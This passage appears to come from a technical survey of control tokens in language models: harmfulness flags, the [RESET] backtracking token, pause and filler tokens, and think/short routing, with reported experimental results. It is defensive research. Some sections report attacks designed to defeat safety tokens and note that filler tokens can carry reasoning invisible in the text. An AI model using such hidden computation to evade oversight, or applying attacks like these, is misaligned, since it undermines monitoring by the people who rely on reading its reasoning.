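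For comparison, Xhonneux and colleagues adapted Jain and colleagues' method by putting the flag at the start of every harmful reply. This fixed flag did only marginally worse than the movable one on most attacks, but the gap was larger on the optimised prompts. The small difference makes sense because the movable flag on Llama and Phi-3.5 is also trained at the first position of every harmful example, and most of the test requests are openly harmful from the start.

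The movable flag had a clearer advantage over the fixed one after an attacker fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples. The provider had stored the flag training as a separate set of weight changes and could add it back afterwards. The movable flag still detected harmful replies well, while the fixed one did poorly. Adding the flag didn't undo useful fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on mathematics problems scored 61.0% without the flag and 62.2% with it.

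The flag also worked in longer conversations, although the model had been trained to use it on single exchanges. Xhonneux and colleagues added harmful requests to the end of 50 harmless chats and found that the flag's probability did not decline as the conversations grew to about 2,000 tokens. In one example, the probability stayed low through a discussion of California's climate spending and jumped when the user asked how to build a bomb.

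But a request like that is openly harmful, so a classifier that saw only the latest message could catch it. A more useful test would use replies like the chemist's speech, where the prompt is innocent and the harm develops gradually. That case is the main reason to want a movable flag, but the published experiments don't isolate it.

### The flag classifies and the provider acts

In the original design, the flag is only a classifier. Training deliberately removes any steering effect, because when D_after is close to zero, the text after the flag has nearly the same distribution as it would without the flag. The provider has to act on the warning, for example by stopping the reply or substituting a refusal.

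In half of the training steps, however, Xhonneux and colleagues hide the request and the earlier reply when computing D_after, so the model has to predict the harmful continuation from the flag alone. This encourages the flag's vector to store information about harmful content. It could also lead the model to produce such content when the flag appears with little other context, which is another reason to keep users from typing it.

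A later version of the paper, with "detection" in the title changed to "mitigation", also uses the flag to change the reply. Examples in the context show the model how to reflect after writing the flag, so it can turn away from a harmful answer or recover from a false alarm. The token then both classifies and steers, but the steering also depends on the examples.

### [RESET]: discard the answer and start again

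*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a mid-answer token that changes what follows. When a reply becomes unsafe, the model writes [RESET] and then a new, safe reply. The program deletes everything up to and including the token before showing the result to the user. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new reply, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

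The training has two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a request and the beginning of an unsafe reply, and learns to continue with [RESET] and a safe reply. The loss leaves out the unsafe beginning so the model doesn't learn to write it.
2. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of replies to favour one over the other. It learns to prefer an unsafe beginning followed by [RESET] and a safe reply over a complete unsafe reply. It also learns to prefer an uninterrupted safe reply over one that resets and becomes unsafe.

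The models rarely reset without preference training (DPO). On 1,033 harmful test prompts, Llama 3 8B reset in 0.2% of replies after the supervised stage and 49.9% after DPO. Gemma 2 2B went from 2.4% to 60.6%.

The table gives the percentage of replies that were unsafe, except in the third row, which gives the percentage of prompts with at least one unsafe reply. The baseline models went through the same two stages of training, but without [RESET].

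| Test | Gemma, baseline | Gemma, [RESET] | Llama, baseline | Llama, [RESET] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| One sample at temperature 1 | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Any of ten samples unsafe | Over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |
| Attacker writes the opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Attack designed to prevent [RESET] | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

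The abstract reports that Llama improved from 6.1% to 1.5%, but the detailed results put its baseline at 5.2%. The gains are large with either baseline, especially when an attacker supplies the opening words. The safety classifier Llama Guard 2 both helped select the training examples and scored the greedy results, so some of the gain could reflect that classifier's criteria.

Llama reset about ten times as often as its baseline gave unsafe replies. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high rate partly to false alarms. The training pairs may contribute to these, because the rejected reply with a needless reset always ends unsafely. The model can learn to reject it for its ending without learning that the reset was unnecessary. DPO may also have raised the rate by making unsafe openings more common, since some preferred replies begin with one. Xhonneux and colleagues avoid DPO because of this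 concern.

False alarms do less harm here than with a refusal token, because the model can write another helpful reply. On the harmful test prompts, resetting delayed the first visible token by about a second and reduced useful output per second by about 12%. A logit bias of −5 on [RESET] removed most of this slowdown while keeping safety similar. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts. On a general test of helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

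A bias of −20, which makes resets much rarer, roughly doubled Llama's rate of unsafe replies, which is direct evidence that the token matters. The doubled rate would still be only about 3%, below the baseline's 5.2%, so some of the improvement seems to come from the training and not from the resets.

However, a reset doesn't guarantee a safe second attempt. On long prompts that resemble handwritten attacks, Llama reset in 84.5% of replies, yet 37% of replies were unsafe. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 21.5% of replies were unsafe despite a reset. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider can prevent this by returning a fixed refusal whenever [RESET] appears. That would use the token purely as a classifier, and each false alarm would become a false refusal.

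### Going back only part of the way

Restarting a reply of several pages is wasteful if only one sentence is the problem. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model return to any point in its reply and replace the text from there. Developers can adjust how readily it does so for each safety policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model write a token for the type of violation, then a [BACKTRACK_BY_X] token that specifies how far to go back. As with category refusal tokens, a developer can make the model more sensitive to some violations than others.

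A program can also do this without a trained token. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), it pauses the reply, prompts the model about the text so far and compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmful" is more likely, the program returns to the last point that passed the check. This works on existing models, but every check requires extra computation, whereas a model already computes the red flag's probability when it generates each token. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a similar defence for models that reason before answering. The program checks the reasoning every 32 tokens, for up to four rounds per prompt. If the model classifies a stretch as harmful, the program discards it and samples a new one.

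### How often does a model change course?

A token such as [RESET] helps only if the model detects a problem after it has started writing. Training can make this more common. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trained models to recover from flawed reasoning, then tested them by having them continue from harmful reasoning written for them. Among the cases where the models reconsidered, 68.9% first did so after the first quarter of their own reasoning. This shows that they weren't only reacting to the end of the inserted text, though reconsidering isn't the same as changing the decision. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, with no reasoning inserted, they reconsidered in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

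*Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives reasoning models a dedicated token that they can write during generation to reflect on their output and recover. The rate on the paper's main harmfulness measure fell from 13.8% to 4.1%. Training models to recover may also improve the beginning of the reply. In one example from *Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, the original model immediately started planning a fabricated news article. The trained model considered the same request and refused without starting on the article.

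## Pause tokens: from fixed delays to pauses the model requests

The tokens described so far all represent a judgement about the prompt or the reply, such as that a request should be refused or that a reply has become harmful. Designers inserted the first pause tokens at fixed positions, without any such judgement, to give the model more computation before it answered. Later methods tie pauses to the model's uncertainty, and in one of them the model outputs a separate token to request more time.

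### Extra positions before the answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which compute one vector per layer for every token in their context. After a prompt of 100 tokens, the first word of the answer therefore depends on 100 vectors in each layer. Goyal, Ji and colleagues considered this limit arbitrary in *Think Before You Speak* (2023). They appended 10 or 50 copies of a pause token to the prompt, ignored the model's output until the last pause, and read the answer from there. With 10 pauses, the first word can depend on 110 vectors per layer. The pauses add no information, but the network can use their vectors to store and combine what it has extracted from the prompt.

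A model with 24 layers processes all the pauses in parallel, so it still performs only 24 steps in sequence. In written reasoning, each new word depends on the words before it, so M words allow roughly 24 × M steps in sequence. Pauses can do less than written reasoning, but they are much faster. Goyal and colleagues estimate that 10 pauses after a 100-token prompt take about as much arithmetic as two extra layers.

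Pretraining text has no marked question and answer, so they inserted pauses at random positions until pauses made up 10% of each training sequence. They left a position out of the loss whenever the next token was a pause, because they wanted the pauses to delay the answer and saw no benefit in teaching the model to write them.

Because of this loss mask, the pause token's probability doesn't reveal a decision about the prompt. Every question in a task also gets the same number of pauses, regardless of difficulty.

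### What fixed pauses achieved in 2023

Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, with and without pauses, then fine-tuned them on nine tasks. The table shows five of these tasks. For models with pauses, it gives the better of the results with 10 and 50 pauses, which slightly overstates the method's benefit.

| Test | No pauses | Pauses only in fine-tuning | Pauses in both stages |
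|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

The abstract reports an 18-point gain on SQuAD, though the detailed results show 19.5. Scores rose by 8 points on CommonsenseQA but by only one point on GSM8K, where scores from repeated fine-tuning runs had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9. These results are for a small model from 2023, and the scores now matter less than what they show about training.

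Pauses helped much less when they were first added during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and they lowered scores on GSM8K and Web Questions. Adding full stops to the prompt of a model with no pause training didn't help. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, which keeps it from making full use of a delay later.

Two further comparisons suggest that the delay itself matters. A model that had pauses in pretraining but none afterwards scored only 38.4 on SQuAD, so better pretraining explains little of the rise to 55.9. A model trained with pauses in both stages also did much worse when it had to answer without any, but this is weaker evidence because the model had not been trained on the task without pauses.

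A smaller model with 130 million parameters gained on six of the nine tasks, but not on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it may not have learned enough different operations to use the extra positions, although one might expect a small model to benefit more because it has more need of extra computation.

### What extra positions make possible

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) built a problem for which empty tokens should help. The model reads a list of multi-digit entries and must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. The entries 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. If a row of dots follows the list, the network can use each dot to add up one pair of entries, and a later layer can check whether a third entry completes any of the sums. A list of 12 entries has 66 such pairs.

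On inputs with 12 entries, a 34-million-parameter model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them. A lack of training is unlikely to explain the gap, because the model without dots made five times as many passes through the data.

But the models had difficulty learning to use the dots. The successful ones saw a mixture of dots and written solutions that listed the sum of every pair. Models trained only on dots, with slightly longer lists, stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. In another version, the written solutions were more like human reasoning, with later steps depending on earlier ones. In eight of nine training runs, nothing the models learned from these solutions transferred to the dots, which can't carry out such steps one after another.

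London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that pauses can enlarge the set of problems a transformer can solve. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. For transformers that store numbers at a fixed precision, London and Kanade showed that:

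- without pauses, the models can solve only some of the problems in AC⁰;
- with polynomially many pauses, they can solve all of them.

The proof assigns a pause to every gate and every wire of a circuit. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires and the next combines them at the gates, so two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates. A model without pauses has only one position per input token, which limits it to circuits too small for some problems in AC⁰.

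If precision increases slowly with input length, models with pauses can solve every problem in the larger class TC⁰, whose gates can also check whether enough of their inputs are on. London and Kanade could not prove that models without pauses do worse in this case.

The proof alone does not explain Goyal and colleagues' results. It may require far more pauses than there are input tokens, while the experiments used 10 or 50. It also concerns what a model could compute if someone set its weights by hand.

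London and Kanade's experiment shows how hard it can be to learn to use pauses. They trained a two-layer model to determine whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. When they trained it only on the final answer, it never beat chance, with or without pauses. They then trained the model to output a value at each pause, where the correct value at pause j was 1 if the string contained at least j ones and 0 otherwise. Alternately adding and subtracting these values gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For a string with three ones, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the number is odd.

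With these hints, the model with pauses learned the task well, while the model without pauses fell to chance accuracy by 100 bits. The two models had different hints, because only the last position in a model without pauses can attend to the whole string. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the extra positions.

### Large models use filler without training

Some larger models benefit from empty tokens, although the earlier results suggested that ordinary models wouldn't. Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with downloadable weights and no pause training. The prompt contained five worked examples with filler, and the models had to answer without written reasoning.

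On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek had to recall two facts and add them, filler raised its accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This would be expected if the benefit comes from computation at the filler positions, because positions before the question can't attend to it.

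Brauer and colleagues then multiplied the activations at the filler positions by the model's output matrix to see what they contained. For a question such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, they found the first number at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

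To test whether the model used these values, the researchers copied the stored vectors at the dots from one system of equations into another with a different intermediate value. The first system's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's candidates for the second. Copying the vectors changed the model's output in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the first system's answer. The dots therefore influence the answer but don't determine it alone.

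This is the most direct evidence that empty tokens provide useful computation. It also means that someone who reads only the text could miss some of a model's reasoning, but Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the activations in 82% to 94% of cases.

### Pauses that protect earlier learning

*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. Fine-tuning on a new task can overwrite what a model learned before, and the paper argues that masked pauses reduce this damage. On this account, the benefit can appear even if the finished model runs without pauses.

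The first experiment used sequences of numbers in which a fixed rule determines each number from the one before. A small model learned one set of rules and then a second set. Half of the runs added a masked pause after every number in the second stage. Runs with and without pauses learned the second set equally well, but the loss on the first set rose to about 6 without pauses and only about 1.5 with them. A loss of 6 means the correct number typically got a probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%.

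The fourfold gap may exaggerate the effect of pauses, because they appeared only with the second set of rules. The model could have used them as a label for which rules to apply, much like a control code. Kim and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this reading, since its guarantee depends on how much a pause changes the model's internal state.

For real tasks, Kim and colleagues propose Masked Boundary Pause, which places a pause after each sentence, reasoning step or line of code. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the first word of the next step from the vector at the full stop that ends the current one. With a masked pause after the full stop, the model predicts that word from the pause instead and is not trained to predict anything from the full stop. The full stop's vector can then carry information that is useful later. Kim and colleagues' linear probes on these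 vectors recovered the current step's result 28% of the time with pauses and 13% without.

The method improved the average over five mathematics tests for all six models they tried:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked Boundary Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.9 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.3 | 63.3 |
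| Qwen3 8B | 64.5 | 66.1 |

One of the five tests, AMC23, has only 40 problems, so each problem moves the five-test average by half a point. Llama 3.2 1B solved seven more of them with pauses, which accounts for 3.5 points of its 6.3-point gain. Without AMC23, Llama's gain is still about 3.5 points and Qwen3 8B's is about 1.5, but Qwen3 1.7B's falls from 2.5 to 0.6.

Better retention also seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement. On two of the tests, Kim and colleagues measured the share of problems Qwen3 1.7B solved before fine-tuning that it still solved afterwards. This was 89.2% without pauses and 90.0% with them. Among problems it had previously got wrong, it now solved 38.2% without pauses and 41.1% with them. These figures imply that newly solved problems contributed about 1.3 points of the 1.7-point gain, and retained ones less than half a point.

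The same goes for general knowledge and language tests. The original Qwen3 1.7B averaged 46.0. After mathematics training, it averaged 47.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and 50.3 with pauses. Retaining the original model's abilities can't by itself explain scores higher than the original's.

### What happens when the model has to predict the pause

Kim and colleagues also varied the position of the pauses in Qwen3 1.7B, but not their number. The last row uses the best positions but includes the pauses in the loss, so the model learns to write them.

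| Where the pauses go | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| Between prompt and response | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| Random positions in the response | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before tokens the model finds unlikely | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| Step boundaries, masked | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| Step boundaries, predicted | 51.3 | 64.9 |

The gains in both mathematics and code disappeared when the model had to predict the pauses. AMC23 again accounts for most of the difference in mathematics, but in code, scores fell on all four tests. The probes on the full stops gave nearly the same results whether or not the model had to predict the pauses, so the loss of accuracy must have another cause.

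This matters for control tokens because a token's probability is informative only if the token was included in the training loss. But putting a pause at every step boundary is a poor test of whether predicting pauses is harmful in general. The model never has to decide whether to pause, and it learns only that a step has ended, which the full stop already shows.

### Pauses where the model is unsure

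The fourth row of the table describes a method by Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning*. It finds the tokens in the training data to which the model gave the lowest probability, inserts pauses just before them, and then fine-tunes the model on the result. According to the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), they developed the method on mathematics and code with three models of up to 8 billion parameters.

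Here the model's uncertainty determines where the pauses go, as with the [IDK] token. But the program inserts the pauses while preparing the data, and the loss still excludes them. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, which tested the method on only one model, it improved results on code but made them considerably worse on mathematics.

A low probability is also an imperfect sign that more computation would help. If a story introduces a new character, the model can't work out the name however long it computes. The answer to a difficult sum may look just as uncertain at first, but a few more steps could settle it.

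*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) trains the model to determine when to use the extra positions. It inserts "thinking" placeholders wherever the model's confidence in the next token falls below a threshold. At each placeholder, the network receives one of its own hidden vectors from the previous position instead of a fixed input vector, so the placeholder's identity only signals the model to keep thinking.

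### A loss that rewards useful waiting

*Catch Your Breath*, a Google DeepMind paper first released in October 2025 and since revised, trains the model directly to request more time. The model outputs "don't know" to make the request, and a pause then enters its input. Because these are separate tokens, "don't know" can act as a classifier while the pause provides the extra computation.

Suppose the model may use up to three steps to predict the next word: the last real token and two pauses. At step i, it outputs "don't know" with probability d_i and otherwise answers. It has to answer at the last step, so d_3 = 0. The probability of answering at step i is the probability of waiting at every earlier step and then stopping:

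s_i = (1 − d_i) × d_1 × … × d_(i−1)

Let the "don't know" probabilities be 0.6, 0.5 and 0. If the model does answer, let the probability that it gives the correct word be t_i, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7:

| Step | "Don't know" (d_i) | Calculation | Answers here (s_i) | Correct if it answers (t_i) | s_i × t_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
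| 3 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The last column adds up to 0.44, which is the model's expected accuracy. The loss is its negative logarithm, −ln 0.44, or about 0.82.

To see how training changes the first "don't know" probability, let V_2 be the expected accuracy if the model waits at step 1. It then answers at step 2 half the time and at step 3 half the time, so V_2 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. The overall expected accuracy is

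V_1 = (1 − d_1) t_1 + d_1 V_2 = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44

and its derivative with respect to d_1 is

V_2 − t_1 = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

The derivative is positive, so training raises d_1. If d_1 went from 0.6 to 0.7, the expected accuracy would rise to 0.48 and the loss would fall to 0.73. If the model already had a 90% chance of being right at step 1, the derivative would be 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and training would make it answer sooner.

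The derivative therefore depends on the difference between answering now and waiting. For the unknown character's name, t_i might be 0.01 at every step, which makes the derivative zero, so training does not push the model to wait even though it is very uncertain. Developers can also multiply the accuracy by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay, so that waiting helps only if accuracy rises enough to offset this penalty.

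The usual loss for pauses uses only the last step's prediction, which here would give −ln 0.7. Expected accuracy cannot exceed the best t_i, so the new loss can improve on the usual one only if an earlier step is sometimes better than the last, or if letting the model choose when to answer improves the predictions themselves. The second possibility seems plausible, because training improves each step's predictions in proportion to how likely the model is to answer there. A step where the model would probably wait can prepare for later steps without also having to produce a good answer.

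Pretraining never rewarded the "don't know" output, so the model also needs a bias towards it to start using it. The 0.9 prior for "don't know" provides this bias through constants added to the logits. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, these constants favour "don't know" over any other token by about 14.6.

### How much requested pauses help

The main tests measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on ordinary web text with up to three pauses after every real token.

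| Pauses per token | Usual pause loss | *Catch Your Breath* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.51 | 10.35 |
| 2 | 10.42 | 10.21 |
| 3 | 10.36 | 10.13 |

Fine-tuning without pauses gave a perplexity of 10.67. One pause with the new loss did about as well as three with the usual loss. The drop in perplexity from 10.36 to 10.13 is only 2.2%, but it is reliable, since three repeat runs with the data in different orders differed by less than 0.01.

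Pauses also increase computation, so another model without pauses received four times as much text per sequence for comparison. Its perplexity was 10.69, so pauses were a better use of the computation. On the older Gemma 1 2B, however, the extra text did slightly better than three pauses with the usual loss (11.95 against 11.98). Only the new loss, at 11.66, was clearly better than both.

The gain seems to depend on the model's control over when to answer. Averaging could also explain part of it, because the new loss combines the predictions of several steps, and a mixture often does better than a single prediction. But when the researchers forced the model to stop at each of the four steps equally often, perplexity became much worse.

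On other tests, the results with three pauses were mixed:

| Test | No pauses | Usual pause loss | *Catch Your Breath* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 24.7 | 24.7 | 27.9 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | 47.6 | 53.2 | 53.9 |

HellaSwag offers four choices, so two of the three models scored at chance and the third only slightly above it. On GSM8K, most of the improvement came from having pauses at all, and the new loss added 0.75 points, a small but statistically significant gain over ten training runs.

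These results also differ from Goyal and colleagues' finding that pauses have little effect when they are first introduced in fine-tuning. *Catch Your Breath* suggests some possible reasons. It puts pauses after every token, whereas Goyal and colleagues inserted them at random and less often. It also gives the first, second and third pause in a row different identities, so the network can use them for different purposes.

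### When the model waits, and what waiting costs

The model tends to request few pauses after fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", whose continuation is obvious, and many after plural nouns such as "students" and "devices", which many different words can follow. This is sensible, but "don't know" only modestly predicts whether another step will help. Its correlation with the gain in accuracy from one more step was 0.38 at the first step, 0.16 at the second and 0.27 at the third. A penalty for delay made the model answer earlier with little increase in perplexity, but barely improved these correlations.

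The requests don't save any computation either. In all the reported experiments, the program inserts the maximum number of pauses after every real token, in both training and use, whether or not the model requests them. "Don't know" only determines which step's prediction the program reads. With three pauses per token, a text of 2,048 tokens fills 8,192 positions. The model can process each token and its pauses in parallel, so the added delay is small, but the pauses still take up three-quarters of the context window.

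*Catch Your Breath* describes a version with a variable number of pauses but leaves testing it to future work. If the program inserted a pause only after a "don't know", easy tokens would need no extra positions, and the model's output would control its next input as well as when it answers. But the program would have to wait for each output before adding another pause or moving on, so the steps could no longer run in parallel.

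## Think and short tokens: learning when to reason

Written reasoning gives a model far more computation than pauses do, but reasoning models write long chains of it even when the question is easy. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) measured this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it wrote 1,919 tokens per answer and got 83.5% right, while a model of the same size that answers briefly wrote 447 tokens and got 85.7% right. Reasoning was worthwhile on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where the reasoning model got 28.0% right and the brief model got 11.3%.

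Some models let the user switch reasoning on or off. Fang and colleagues wanted the model to choose, so they trained it to begin every output with a control token, either [think] before long reasoning or [short] before a brief answer. No dataset lists which questions need reasoning, because that depends on the model, just as uncertainty about facts does. So they used supervised fine-tuning to teach the two styles and reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use each.

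### Teaching both styles first

For the warm-up, Fang and colleagues collected two answers to every question. The long one came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and the short one from a small model that writes concise mathematical solutions. They put [think] before the long answer and [short] before the short one, then fine-tuned the 1.5B model on both.

This stage teaches steering but almost no classification. Every question appears once with each token, so the best prediction for the first position is 50% for each, whatever the question. What follows the token, however, differs enormously. Fang and colleagues inserted the tokens by hand after the warm-up, with these results for the largest of three training sets:

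| Test | [think]: accuracy | Tokens | [short]: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.7% | 18,685 | 8.0% | 3,977 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 83.6% | 6,209 | 72.8% | 989 |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 2,363 | 82.0% | 441 |

Since a person chose the token for every question, the difference in length must come from the token.

### Learning from groups of answers

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The difficulty is deciding what counts as better, since a score that is excellent on a hard question may be poor on an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) solves this by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing each with the group's average. If answer i gets a reward of r_i in a group of G answers, its advantage is

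A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it in the others. Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Fang and colleagues left out this step because it can introduce a bias when questions vary in difficulty. To keep the model from changing too fast, training limits how much one update can shift a token's probability (clipping) and penalizes the model for drifting away from how it was before this stage.

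A correct short answer gets a reward of 1, a correct long answer gets 1 − g, and a wrong answer gets −1, where g is a penalty for reasoning between 0 and 1. If g = 0.2 and the model samples four short and four long answers, with three of each correct, the average reward is 0.425. Subtracting this average gives an advantage of 0.575 for each correct short answer, 0.375 for each correct long one and −1.425 for each wrong one. The average advantage is 0.075 for the short answers and −0.075 for the long ones, so this group pushes the model slightly towards [short].

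### What the reward teaches

Let a_s be the model's accuracy on a question when it answers briefly, and a_l its accuracy when it reasons. The expected rewards are

short: a_s − (1 − a_s) = 2a_s − 1

long: (1 − g)a_l − (1 − a_l) = (2 − g)a_l − 1

The short answer is better when 2a_s > (2 − g)a_l, or

a_s > (1 − g/2) a_l

With g = 0.2, the model should answer briefly only if the short answer's accuracy is more than 90% of the long answer's. If reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, a short answer must succeed more than 81% of the time, a loss of less than nine percentage points. On a harder question, where reasoning succeeds 30% of the time, a short answer must succeed more than 27% of the time, a loss of less than three points.

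The reward penalizes reasoning by the same amount whether the model writes 1,000 tokens or 20,000. If the model can't solve a question with or without reasoning, both choices earn −1, so the reward doesn't favor the short answer, even though long reasoning is most wasteful on these questions.

### Why ordinary training collapses

Ordinary GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in an answer. Let L_0 be the term for the control token and L_1 to L_T the terms for the T tokens after it. Leaving out the penalty for drift, the contribution of one answer is

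(L_0 + L_1 + … + L_T) / (T + 1)

The control token gets a weight of roughly 1/5,000 in a long answer of about 5,000 tokens, and about 1/500 in a short answer of 500 tokens. The token that determines whether the model reasons therefore has little influence on training in either case, and ten times less when it is [think].

With this objective, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 answers sampled per update were long, and the model chose [short] regardless of difficulty. Fang and colleagues call this mode collapse and attribute it to the unequal weights, which let answers that favour [short] dominate.

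That explanation seems incomplete, because the larger weight also applies to the penalties for wrong short answers. There could be a further bias if wrong answers are longer than correct ones. Suppose half the answers in each style are correct, with an advantage of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and that correct short answers have 400 tokens and wrong ones 600. The average push towards [short] is (1/400 − 1/600) / 2, or about 0.0004. If [think] answers are ten times as long, the push towards [think] is only about 0.00004. The model would then drift towards [short] even if neither style were better.

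Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *AdaThinking-E* with a model that answers questions about document images. Plain GRPO quickly made the model skip reasoning on every question, which they also attribute to the higher weight per token in short answers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite collapse in *ADaPT*. When they rewarded only correctness, their model reasoned at length about almost every question, including easy ones.

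*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a more general reason, which it calls routing collapse. If one style has a slight advantage, the model samples it more often, and training then reinforces it more often. Once all eight answers in a group have the same style, GRPO cannot compare the two styles, so the model has little chance of rediscovering the other one.

### A fixed weight for the deciding token

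The remedy in Thinkless, called decoupled GRPO, takes the control token out of the average:

w L_0 + (L_1 + … + L_T) / T

The weight w is 1/1,000 for every answer, which is half the token's ordinary weight in a 500-token answer and five times its ordinary weight in a 5,000-token one. The stability therefore seems to come from weighting the decision equally in both styles, not from giving it more weight overall.

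With this change, the share of short answers first fell and then rose. The model initially chose [think] more often because its long answers were more accurate. As training improved the short answers, they began to receive higher rewards, and the model used them for more questions. The accuracy of long answers fell in the second half of training, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the model using them for a harder mix of questions.

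Fang and colleagues also tried a weight of 0.5, 500 times larger. The model started giving short, always correct answers to some questions sooner, but it settled too early on when to use each style. With a large weight, it soon learns to use [think] on questions it at first fails in the short style. It then stops practising short answers to those questions, though further training might have made them good enough. They compare the outcome to a classifier that sorts questions by the model's initial accuracy.

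Other methods also target this token. Wang and colleagues reward the model for being undecided between the two tokens early in training and for clearly favouring one later. *ADaPT* applies its efficiency reward only to the think token, so training never penalises the reasoning itself for being long.

### What Thinkless saved

Fang and colleagues compared the finished model with the original, which always reasons, and with a router. The router is a separate language model that estimates each question's difficulty and sends it to the reasoning model or to one that answers briefly. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

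| Test | Original model | Router | Thinkless | Thinkless answers with [think] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% (18,063) | 16.7% (9,296) | 27.3% (7,099) | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% (5,675) | 79.5% (2,748) | 81.8% (2,555) | 52% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% (3,029) | 92.5% (795) | 94.6% (1,144) | 26% |
| GSM8K | 83.5% (1,919) | 85.9% (563) | 84.2% (624) | 13% |

Thinkless reasons more often on harder tests and uses far fewer tokens than the original. Not all of this reduction in tokens comes from choosing [short]. On AIME, Thinkless reasoned about every question and still used 61% fewer tokens, so reinforcement learning must have shortened the reasoning itself, and it probably did the same on the other tests.

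The drop from 86.1% to 81.8% on MATH-500 is substantial, at about 21 more wrong answers in 500. The choice of token may not be the main cause. After the warm-up, the model scored at most 83.6% even when it always reasoned, so more than half of the loss occurred before the model had learned to choose.

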